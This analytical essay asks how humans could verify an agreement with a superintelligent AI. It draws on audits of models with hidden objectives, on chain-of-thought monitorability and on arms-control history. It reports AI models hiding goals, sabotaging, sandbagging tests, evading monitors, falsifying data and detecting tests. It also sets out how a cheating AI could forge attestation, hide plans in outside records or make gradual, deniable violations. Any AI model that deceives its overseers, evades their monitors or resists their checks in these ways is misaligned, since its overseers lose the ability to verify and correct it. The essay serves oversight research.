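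These theorems don't show that any actual AI has a backdoor, or that one could stay hidden in a large language model from somebody who could inspect its weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker installs a trigger only through the labels on training examples, an investigator with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger by repeating the training. The investigator still has to obtain the examples, including some that set off the trigger. A superintelligence that could write its own weights wouldn't be limited to installing triggers through labels.

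### What auditors can find

Researchers measure how much people can read in a model by hiding something in it and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran the experiment on a larger scale. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI write many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

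If the commission treated every undiscovered secret as a pass, the best tool would pass 42% of broken cars, which is above the buyer's limit of 24%. That comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, because a buyer only has to learn that a car is broken, not what is wrong with it. The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models. But all 56 models were hiding something, so the results don't show how often such an audit would flag a model that was hiding nothing.

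The study also shows that training can make a model harder to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% of the time on the hardest. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions. A small research team produced this difference, and a superintelligence could presumably do much more to resist an audit.

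Most of the successful tools worked by getting the model to talk. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would matter more if a model lied about itself or kept quiet. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a planted rule that used at most four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some didn't explain it and some described a false one. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others.

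Tools that looked inside the model did no better than asking it when the explanations were true. When explanations were false or missing, the best of these tools improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit. A rule about four facts is far simpler than anything the commission would want to know about a superintelligence's values.

A newer method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how one copy of the model writes an explanation of a snapshot of that activity, and a second copy tries to recreate the snapshot from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the recreation is close. Anthropic tested the method on a model with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who lacked the training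 data that implanted the motive discovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

In 16% of trials testing whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool also found signs that the model suspected a test, although the model never said so. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. But the explanations sometimes invent details, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. If the commission used this method on a superintelligence, the translators would be copies of the superintelligence, so the commission would again be relying on its testimony.

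Auditors do better against a model that isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to evade the audit. With an automated agent's help, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary flagged only one saboteur. The agent had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into averages. A commission that received only summaries could miss saboteurs in the same way.

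Better tools may not close the gap, because the models are changing too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

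### Whether the disclosed program is the one running

Even if the commission understood and trusted the program it received, it would still have to check that the AI's factories were running that program. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the disclosed file, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the running software. But the machine reporting the second fingerprint could report a false one. Some processors sign such reports with a secret key built into the chip. In 2018 researchers extracted keys of this kind from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow, and an AI that designed or made the chips would have an easier task.

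The commission could also run its own copy on a random sample of the inputs the AI had received and compare the answers. As with spot checks on the AI's own answers, this would catch frequent differences but not rare ones. If the real program gave a different answer once in a million times, 300 comparisons would have a 0.03% chance of revealing it. The commission would also need a true record of the inputs, the random numbers the AI had used, and computers powerful enough to run a superintelligence.

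Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an earlier check, in which the company uses interactive proofs to show the bank that it carried out an agreed training method correctly. The company could hide a backdoor in the starting numbers, so the bank would have to supply them or make the company prove that they were random. This suits a customer who knows which method it wants and lacks only the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the company also supplies the expertise. Humans who asked a superintelligence for a trustworthy mind would be in that position.

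A match between the two programs might not show that the AI will keep the agreement either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an AI may change its surroundings before it makes itself readable. For example, the AI could pay a company to open a secret data centre in five years, erase its own memory of the payment, and then disclose itself completely. The commission would find no plan to break the agreement in the AI, because the plan would be in the company's records.

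### Partial reading as one check among several

The car test shows why a partial reading of a mind could be enough if other evidence fills the gaps. Suppose AuditBench's best tool passed 95% of innocent models, a figure the study doesn't give, and 42% of guilty ones. A pass would raise the buyer's confidence from 50% to only about 69%, short of the 80% she needs to buy the car. A pass on a second test, just as good and with independent errors, would raise it to about 84%.

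Errors in two readings of the same mind are probably correlated. On the hardest models in AuditBench, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points. A model that had learned to resist one tool usually resisted the others. The commission would gain more by combining one reading with a different kind of evidence, such as river temperatures, because an AI that had learned to disguise its thoughts would still have to get rid of the heat from its computing.

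Reading is also more useful for finding leads than for ruling out hidden behaviour. Some of the AuditBench models were secretly hostile to AI regulation, and in one group the unaided investigator found this in one run out of 16. With a tool that displayed concepts active inside the model, it noticed several related to regulation, asked about particular laws, and used the answers to confirm the hostility in eight runs out of 16.

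The commission could use a reading in the same way. If the reading seemed to show the AI thinking about a particular valley, the commission could send inspectors there, and a false lead would mean only a wasted trip. But many false leads can hinder an investigation. Another AuditBench tool, meant to make models more honest, made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

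A reading couldn't prove a violation, because none of the settlement's six clauses restricts what the AI wants. It could justify an extra inspection or, if the drafters had provided for it, a delay before the next stage of territory. The benefit would also differ between the two terms, because a lead about a hidden power station gives inspectors something to look for on the ground, while a lead about a plan to sway an election might leave them with nothing to check except more readings of the same mind.

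## What the stronger party can do to be believed

The commission could use every tool described so far and still be unsure about an AI that had kept all its terms. An AI that complied would want the commission to know, because a suspicious commission might withhold the next stage of territory or end the settlement. Saying so would not help, because a cheating AI would say the same, so it would have to do something that a cheating AI would not do.

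### Whether a cheat could afford the same gesture

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action can convey something that a statement can't. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but it is easier for productive workers, so a certain amount costs them 0.75 and costs unproductive workers 1.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has that schooling and 1 to anyone who doesn't, it raises anyone's wage by 1. Only productive workers gain by getting it, so employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

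The commission could apply the same test to any gesture by asking whether an AI that meant to cheat would still gain by making it. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to an honest AI, which gets a peaceful settlement, and 100 to a cheat, which also gets a chance to break out. If the AI destroyed resources worth 8 to prove its sincerity, a cheat would do the same and still be 92 ahead. Requiring it to destroy 50 would be worse, because an honest AI would refuse and only a cheat would agree. A gesture can separate the two only if an honest AI loses less than 10 by making it and a cheat loses more than 100. In Spence's example, a cost twice as high was enough because the higher wage was worth the same to everyone.

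*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closest worked analogy to the settlement, a problem between governments. In its scenario, the United States is about to gain overwhelming power from AI, and its rivals might start a war to prevent this. Both a restrained and an aggressive American government would want to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would also want to dominate its rivals afterwards. If either government would lose 10 units of value in the war and the aggressive one would gain 90 from dominance, the restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to reassure the rivals, and the aggressive one would accept up to 100. Patell and Guest prove that in their model no sacrifice made in advance can show the rivals which government they face. The rivals are in the commission's position, except that they can still fight.

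### Making a broken promise expensive

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends something it can't get back, such as the money to mobilise an army. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalised only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

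Tying hands can work when sinking costs fails, even if it doesn't reveal who is honest. If dominance is worth 90 and breaking the promise carries a penalty of at least 90, both governments in Patell and Guest's model make the promise and keep it. Their rivals never learn which one they faced, but don't need to. A penalty of 100 or more could also expose the aggressive government, but only if it would rather fight now than sign and leave its power unused. The commission should therefore also value gestures that a cheat could copy, if they would make cheating unprofitable.

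The penalty has to stay large after the balance of power changes, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country, or an AI, that has grown a thousand times richer. Reputation may also matter less to a party that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of European colonists, who broke some of their treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

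The rivals also need reason to believe that the stronger party will stay restrained. Suppose they would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated. Even if they were certain that the present government was restrained, they should trust it only if the chance of its becoming aggressive was at most 10/100, or 10%. Historians can estimate how often governments' policies change with elections and retirements, but nobody could make such an estimate for an AI that rewrites itself.

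Patell and Guest suggest putting assets where the other side can destroy them. A country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. The AI could likewise run much of its computing in data centres that humans guard and can disconnect by hand. An honest AI would lose little by doing this, while a cheat would lose the computing just when it needed it. A cheat could build other data centres first or capture the guarded ones. But capturing them would mean attacking two targets at once, which Patell and Guest think is harder than attacking one.

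Penalties can also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Automatic penalties would shorten the decision time in the commission's timing rule but make false alarms more damaging.

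### How other governments have tried to be believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied Spence's idea to states that mistrust each other. He argued that a gesture reassures if it is too risky for a state that plans to exploit the other side, but acceptable to one that wants to cooperate. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that a state's choice of weapons can be such a gesture. A state that wants only security can give up forces that are mainly useful for attack, which a state planning a conquest would need. The signal works only if observers can tell which forces are mainly for attack.

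In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, and asked for nothing in return. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault units and river-crossing equipment. A defending army could spare the river-crossing equipment much more easily than one planning to invade West Germany. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave. The Soviet Union still had more tanks in Europe than NATO, and American officials remained wary for months. Kydd treats the cuts as one of several steps that gradually changed Western opinion, ending with Gorbachev's decision not to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989.

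South Africa had to convince others that it had given up weapons nobody had officially known about. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. No inspectors had watched the dismantling, and officials had destroyed many of the design documents. But the uranium from the bombs still existed, and so did the daily operating records of the plant that had enriched it. The government let IAEA inspectors go almost anywhere, interview staff and compare the uranium with the records. They found the two broadly consistent, although they couldn't account for every kilogram. A government hiding a seventh bomb would have taken a large risk by giving inspectors this access, while South Africa gained from ending its isolation.

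Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, in 1991, but had kept much less evidence. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages, and they made hundreds of visits without finding any stockpiles. But Iraq couldn't prove what had happened to the anthrax and nerve agent it said it had destroyed. In early 2003 it was still digging up bomb fragments and proposing soil tests to support its account. It had deceived inspectors for years, and Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and American investigators later concluded that the stockpiles had not existed. More inspections might have satisfied the inspectors, but perhaps not the American government.

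An AI that finds an unregistered data centre built by one of its own subsidiaries should switch it off, call the commission, and keep the machines and delivery records until inspectors have examined them. Quietly demolishing the building would also end the violation, but if satellite analysts later noticed the cleared site, the AI would be in the same position as Iraq, which secretly destroyed banned weapons in 1991 and then struggled to prove that it had.

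### What an AI could offer

The AI could give up capabilities, as Gorbachev gave up river-crossing equipment. Patell and Guest call a step that permanently removes an option a foreclosure guarantee. Giving up the ability to design weapons would pass the test, because an honest AI could do without it more easily than a cheating one could. But the commission would have to confirm that the AI lacked the ability, and an AI can fail a capability test on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a model released that September, could do this when instructed to, and could evade monitors built specifically to catch it. The commission would also have to confirm that no hidden AI had the ability. Patell and Guest add that an AI without it might still build a successor that had it. Physical assets are easier to give up convincingly, because inspectors can watch a chip factory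 being demolished.

Operating more slowly would give the commission more warning. It would delay an honest AI somewhat, but it could keep a cheating AI from breaking out before humans responded. The AI must not be able to speed up again at will, though. A speed limit in its own software depends on the AI keeping its word, whereas an AI with few chip factories would need months or years to build more.

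A simpler design would also make the AI easier to check. An honest AI that replaced itself with a program people could understand might lose nearly everything it valued, and the commission would still need to know that this program, and no other, was running. The AI would give up less by using simple programs for particular jobs. A dam controller that follows 200 lines of published rules leaves a dishonest AI very little room to hide anything, and an honest one might lose only a little efficiency by using it.

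Allowing inspection at any time is the closest equivalent to South Africa's offer. It would cause an honest AI some disruption and could expose a cheat's secret installations. But a cheat could also agree to inspections if it could predict them, or if it was hiding a plan rather than a building. Refusing doesn't prove cheating either, because an honest AI might fear attack.

MIRI's warning that an AI could leave itself a way around its own safeguards is persuasive for complicated devices that the AI designs and humans install. It is less persuasive for a demolished factory, because demolition leaves no mechanism for the AI to bypass. Humans could design the safeguards themselves and ask the AI only to accept them. The AI might still find a flaw, but it would have had no chance to plant one. Humans could also demand a formal proof with any design the AI supplied.

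MIRI could object that a superintelligence would soon rebuild the factory, find a flaw in any human-designed safeguard, and exploit whatever the formal proof left out. The replies therefore make a stronger case that humans can gain time than that they can gain a permanent guarantee. Their value depends on whether humans would use that time to keep some ability to respond.

### Reasoning that people can follow

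The AI could also offer to explain itself in a way that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to do this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school maths problems made its solutions harder for people to check in a limited time. They then trained a small model to judge solutions, and rewarded a larger model for convincing the judge of correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and of wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. They repeated the training over several rounds so that both models improved.

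People became better at checking the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. The helpful model got fewer problems right than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. A clear explanation fails the separating test because a cheat can learn to write one too. The training also relied on known answers, which the commission would not have for most of its questions.

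Newer, more capable models aren't reliably easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often this led them to the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 came eleventh for helping weaker models. More accurate models had a modest tendency to help less (a correlation of −0.39), but one of the next most accurate models came first, so greater ability doesn't have to make reasoning less useful to a weaker reader.

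A polished explanation is also different from a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes while it works on a problem. Researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading this reasoning, and they call its usefulness for this purpose monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for such monitoring to work. The model must need to write out its reasoning for difficult tasks, in language that people can read, and the text must reflect how it reached its answer. A monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour from the text, and must do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

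Nobody designed models to meet these conditions permanently. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats a warning by Tomek Korbak and colleagues that monitorability is fortunate rather than inevitable. Developers can lose it by punishing what a model writes in its reasoning, as in the OpenAI experiment where a model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They can also lose it if models no longer need to write out their reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), leading models can, without writing out any reasoning, do tasks that take people minutes, and the length of such tasks has doubled about every year since 2019.

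OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning or none at all, and the gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

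OpenAI also tested whether models could obey instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers gave Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its work on a difficult problem inside unrelated text. The online commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes that the evidence justifies this reassurance.

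An innocent-looking transcript is weaker evidence of honesty when a model has more control over its reasoning. Suppose the commission thinks an AI is equally likely to be honest or planning a breach, and an honest AI always produces a clean transcript. If a cheating AI could produce one only 1.7% of the time, reading a clean transcript would raise the commission's confidence that the AI is honest to about 98%. If it could do so 60.9% of the time, confidence would rise to only about 62%. The calculation shows only why the increase matters, because OpenAI's percentages measure obedience to odd instructions, which is different from hiding a plan.

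Astra may also be better behaved than its predecessor, but this is hard to establish. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, in Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's real intentions.

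Other developers have reported similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still readable, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements and let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning. They think this would make a decline embarrassing, but note that OpenAI released Astra after disclosing one. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some unspecified limit without new ways of showing that its models are safe.

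An AI that wanted people to believe its reasoning could adopt a design that had to write in order to think. Such a design would slow an honest AI somewhat and take away a cheat's privacy, so it could pass the separating test. The commission could check whether the AI needed to write by preventing it from writing and seeing whether it could still solve the same problems. But a cheat could pass by deliberately failing to solve them.

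## Detecting small, gradual and deniable violations

An AI that had made all these gestures could still break the agreement a little at a time. Suppose it uses 10.02 gigawatts one year and 10.05 the next. Then a delivery robot turns up ten metres inside a school gate, and the AI says a contractor sent it. The commission might notice all of this and do nothing, because the violations would seem too minor to justify ending a working settlement.

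In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates gradual violation with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades a little deeper, arguing that his depth averages out because he goes back and forth. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

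Schelling's explanation is that most commitments are vague about minor violations. No country would start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border, so every promise to defend a border has some threshold below which it doesn't apply, and usually nobody knows where that threshold is. A rival can look for it by trespassing. If anyone objects, the rival says the trespass was an accident, and if nobody does, it has a precedent for going further.

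### Why a slice goes unanswered

The name "salami tactics" goes back at least to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said that he had cut off his rivals like slices of salami. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, models the choice facing the defender after each slice. The aggressor first carries out a fait accompli, a change that it makes without the other side's consent. The defender can then accept the change or retaliate. Let r be the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation would undo the change, i the influence the defender has just lost, and x the further losses it expects if it lets this one pass. It accepts when

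r > v × (i + x).

Suppose that the defender would lose 10 by retaliating, that retaliation would succeed half the time, and that the slice is worth 2. If the defender thinks this slice is the last, its expected gain from retaliating is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than 10, so it accepts the loss. If it expects nineteen more slices of the same size, the expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20, so it retaliates. A commission that judged each breach separately would in effect treat every slice as the last, which is why Baker wanted to detect patterns of marginal violations.

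The aggressor therefore has a reason to make every slice look like the final one. Maass describes states doing this by claiming limited aims, appealing to principles the other side accepts, or blaming private citizens. The aggressor also has a reason to make changes that are hard to undo. If v falls to 0.1 in the example, the right side is only 4, and the defender gives in even though it can see all twenty slices coming. A superintelligence would be well placed to raise r by making humans depend on it and to lower v by building things they didn't know how to dismantle.

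### Mischief Reef

In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had put up huts on stilts on Mischief Reef, in the South China Sea about 240 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. China said they were shelters for fishermen. In 1998 and 1999 it replaced some of them with concrete buildings. In January 2015 dredgers began pumping sand onto the reef, and they soon made more than 5 square kilometres of land, on which China built a runway over 2.5 kilometres long. That September President Xi Jinping said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building. By the end of 2016 satellite photographs showed what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on the reef.

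An international tribunal ruled in July 2016 that the reef was in waters where only the Philippines had the right to build. China rejected the ruling, and the runway is still there. The Philippines could perhaps have removed a few huts in 1995, but removing an airbase would mean a war that the Philippines would appear to have started. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* notes the same difficulty with the Chinese bases.

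States take a lot of territory this way. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Maass cites Altman's finding that this is roughly nine times the number of gains made by threats. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman also writes in his book *Taking Territory* that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued.

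Strategists call such cases gray-zone conflict. Mazarr's *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015) uses the term for campaigns that pursue their aims gradually and avoid open conventional war. The term combines small size, slow pace and deniability, which don't always occur together. The dredging at Mischief Reef was small only compared with the war it would have taken to stop it. It was fast, commercial satellites photographed it, and China openly acknowledged the work. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, its soldiers wore no insignia and its government at first denied sending them, but the seizure was large and took only weeks.

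The commission would need different remedies for small, deniable and gradual violations. When a violation is small, the commission knows what the AI has done but has no response that the violation justifies. When it is deniable, the commission knows that something has happened but can't show that the AI did it, so it needs better evidence of cause. A gradual violation may never stand out from ordinary variation, so detecting it is a statistical problem.

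### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the statistical problem for decades, because a country could steal plutonium from its own plant a few grams at a time. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, it should have 120 left. If inspectors measure only 118, the other 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Every large plant has some, since plutonium sticks to pipes, ends up in waste and is hard to measure exactly. The measured amount can also be higher than expected. In 2005 the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, had 0.6 kilograms more than it should have had, according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*.

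Tokai had an earlier, much larger discrepancy. Power stations calculated how much plutonium was in the fuel they sent to the plant, and the plant measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. By September 2002, after 25 years, the measured total was 206 kilograms lower than the calculated one. That is about 8 kilograms a year, or one IAEA significant quantity.

*核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), gives the ministry's explanation for a discrepancy of about 206 kilograms in the plutonium accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant. About 106 kilograms had gone into tanks of liquid waste without passing through the tank where the plant measured its plutonium. Another 29 kilograms had decayed radioactively before the plant measured it, and 12 kilograms had stuck to the metal tubes that held the fuel. The ministry attributed the remaining 59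 kilograms, about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, to errors in measurement and calculation.

The IAEA accepted the correction and said that nobody had diverted any plutonium. But 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone couldn't have ruled out diversion. The IAEA also relied on seals, cameras and inspections. The correction was slow, too. Inspectors agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks, and by 1998 they had told it that their measurements didn't match the plant's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The final figures came out five years later, and the ministry admitted that this was too long.

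Tokai is not unusual. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 study in which Marvin Miller found that the IAEA couldn't meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. At another Japanese plant, which made plutonium fuel, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment. Lyman (1998), in *Japan’s Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*, describes a multi-year, $100 million programme that reduced this to less than 10 kilograms.

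### How long a slow theft stays hidden

Suppose that honest measurement errors at a nuclear plant have a standard deviation of 8 kilograms a year, and that a thief takes 2.4 kilograms a year, or 0.3 standard deviations. By the fourth year he has enough for a bomb. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, they will investigate any year in which more than 13.2 kilograms (1.645 standard deviations) appear to be missing. This happens in 9% of years with a theft, compared with 5% of honest years. Repeating the test every year doesn't help, because over 30 years an honest plant would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

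The inspectors can do better by adding up the yearly discrepancies and testing the total. The thefts accumulate while the random errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of years. After 30 years the thief has taken 72 kilograms, and the total error has a standard deviation of 8 × √30, or about 44. The inspectors would raise the alarm at 1.645 × 44, also about 72, so they have a 50% chance of catching him. After 100 years he has taken 240 kilograms and the alarm level is about 132, so the chance rises to 91%. They must choose the test date in advance, because testing the running total every year would again produce too many false alarms.

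This calculation assumes that the inspectors know how much plutonium the plant should have. At Tokai they were comparing a measurement with a calculated amount that might itself have been wrong. Suppose that this baseline is off by the same unknown amount every year, with a standard deviation of 2.4 kilograms. Unlike the measurement errors, this error never cancels, so its total grows in proportion to time, just as the total stolen does.

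If the violation is d and the uncertainty in the baseline is b, both in standard deviations per period, then after n periods the total violation stands out from the total error by

d × n / √(n + b² × n²)

standard deviations. As n increases, this approaches d/b, which here is 0.3/0.3 = 1. A violation that stands out by only one standard deviation sets off a 5% alarm about 26% of the time.

| Periods of evidence | Chance of detection, baseline known | Chance of detection, baseline uncertain by 0.3 |
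|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 50% | 21% |
| 100 | 91% | 24% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 26% |

A better baseline raises that limit, but more years of data and more accurate scales don't. If the baseline uncertainty fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the limit would rise to 91%. The progress at Tokai came from this kind of work, when technicians sampled the waste tanks and measured the discarded tubes. If inspectors treated the baseline as exact when they tested the total after 100 periods, they would accuse an honest plant 30% of the time instead of 5%.

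A thief who understood this calculation would steal less than the uncertainty in the baseline. A superintelligence might also increase that uncertainty, for instance by redesigning its factories every year so that the previous year's figures no longer applied.

### When no single act is a breach

Diverting plutonium is a breach, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a harder case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which humans lose control of their society although nobody breaks a rule. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and listen to them. That reason would weaken if AI did nearly all the work and the state depended on taxes from AI companies.

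People can be disempowered without any AI seeking power. Firms use AI because their competitors do, ministries use AI advisers because they are faster, and those that hold out lose ground. The companies that profit can then spend money to change the law and public opinion, which makes the next step easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but decide less and less, which could look like an economic boom. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford food or land because AI systems outbid them.

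The settlement's drafters might try to cover this with a term saying that human influence shall not decline. To check it, the commission would need a measure of influence, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States this share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Suppose that chance events change it by about 1 percentage point in a typical year and that the AI pushes it down by 0.3 points a year, the same proportions as in the plutonium example. After 30 years the share would have fallen to about 51%, and the commission would have a 50% chance of detecting the push. The chance would not reach 91% until the share had fallen to about 30%.

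The real share has been stable for a century, which suggests that its chance movements partly reverse themselves. That would make detection quicker. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows what the share would have been without the AI, since ageing populations, trade and ordinary automation by human companies could also move it by 0.3 points a year. If that uncertainty is as large as the violation, the commission would have only a 24% chance of detecting the violation even after a century. A gradual change in what people believe would be even harder to separate from the change that would have happened anyway.

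Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which disempowerment proceeds this smoothly include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and that a society on its way to disempowerment would probably see serious conflict. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Fear of losing control could likewise change politics long before anyone had lost it.

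Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that if people tried to use the state to protect their economic power, companies would use economic power to influence the state. Jedlička is right that this assumes the resistance loses, but the mechanisms he lists don't show that it would win. If history branches and reverses as often as he thinks, people have a better chance of stopping the process, but past trends give the commission a worse baseline for judging whether the AI is causing it.

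### Lines, ledgers and old records

A bright line is a rule that makes any crossing obvious, such as "no device under the AI's control operates in a listed court". It helps most against small violations, because nobody has to decide how much is too much. But as with the electricity limit, the other party can still do anything the rule permits. For example, the 1972 SALT agreement let each side enlarge its missile silos by no more than 10–15%. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) points out that a silo 15% longer and 15% wider has about 52% more volume. The agreement also banned turning launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, without defining "heavy". The Soviet Union then replaced a missile of 69 cubic metres with one of about 100, in silos that American intelligence never found to exceed the limit.

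Schelling suggests a remedy for lines that nobody can draw exactly. A country that can't respond to every small trespass can get a reputation for occasionally responding out of all proportion, like a landowner who places a few booby traps at random. The commission could do this by drawing lots, so that the AI loses a stage of territory for one minor breach in ten. If a breach gains the AI 1 unit and a stage is worth 20, the AI would lose 2 units on average per breach. But the lottery would also apply to false findings, and with the 50 a year in the earlier example, a compliant AI would lose about five stages annually.

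A cumulative ledger records small breaches and triggers a response when their total passes a set limit, so that breaches aren't each judged alone. Good conduct mustn't cancel bad in the ledger, or the AI could argue, like Schelling's wading child, that it all averages out. The AI could still stop just short of the limit, so the drafters would have to set one they could tolerate the AI reaching. They would also need a common unit, and it's hard to say how many unregistered computers equal one bribed official. The ledger can only add up breaches that the commission has noticed, so it does much less against slow or deniable ones.

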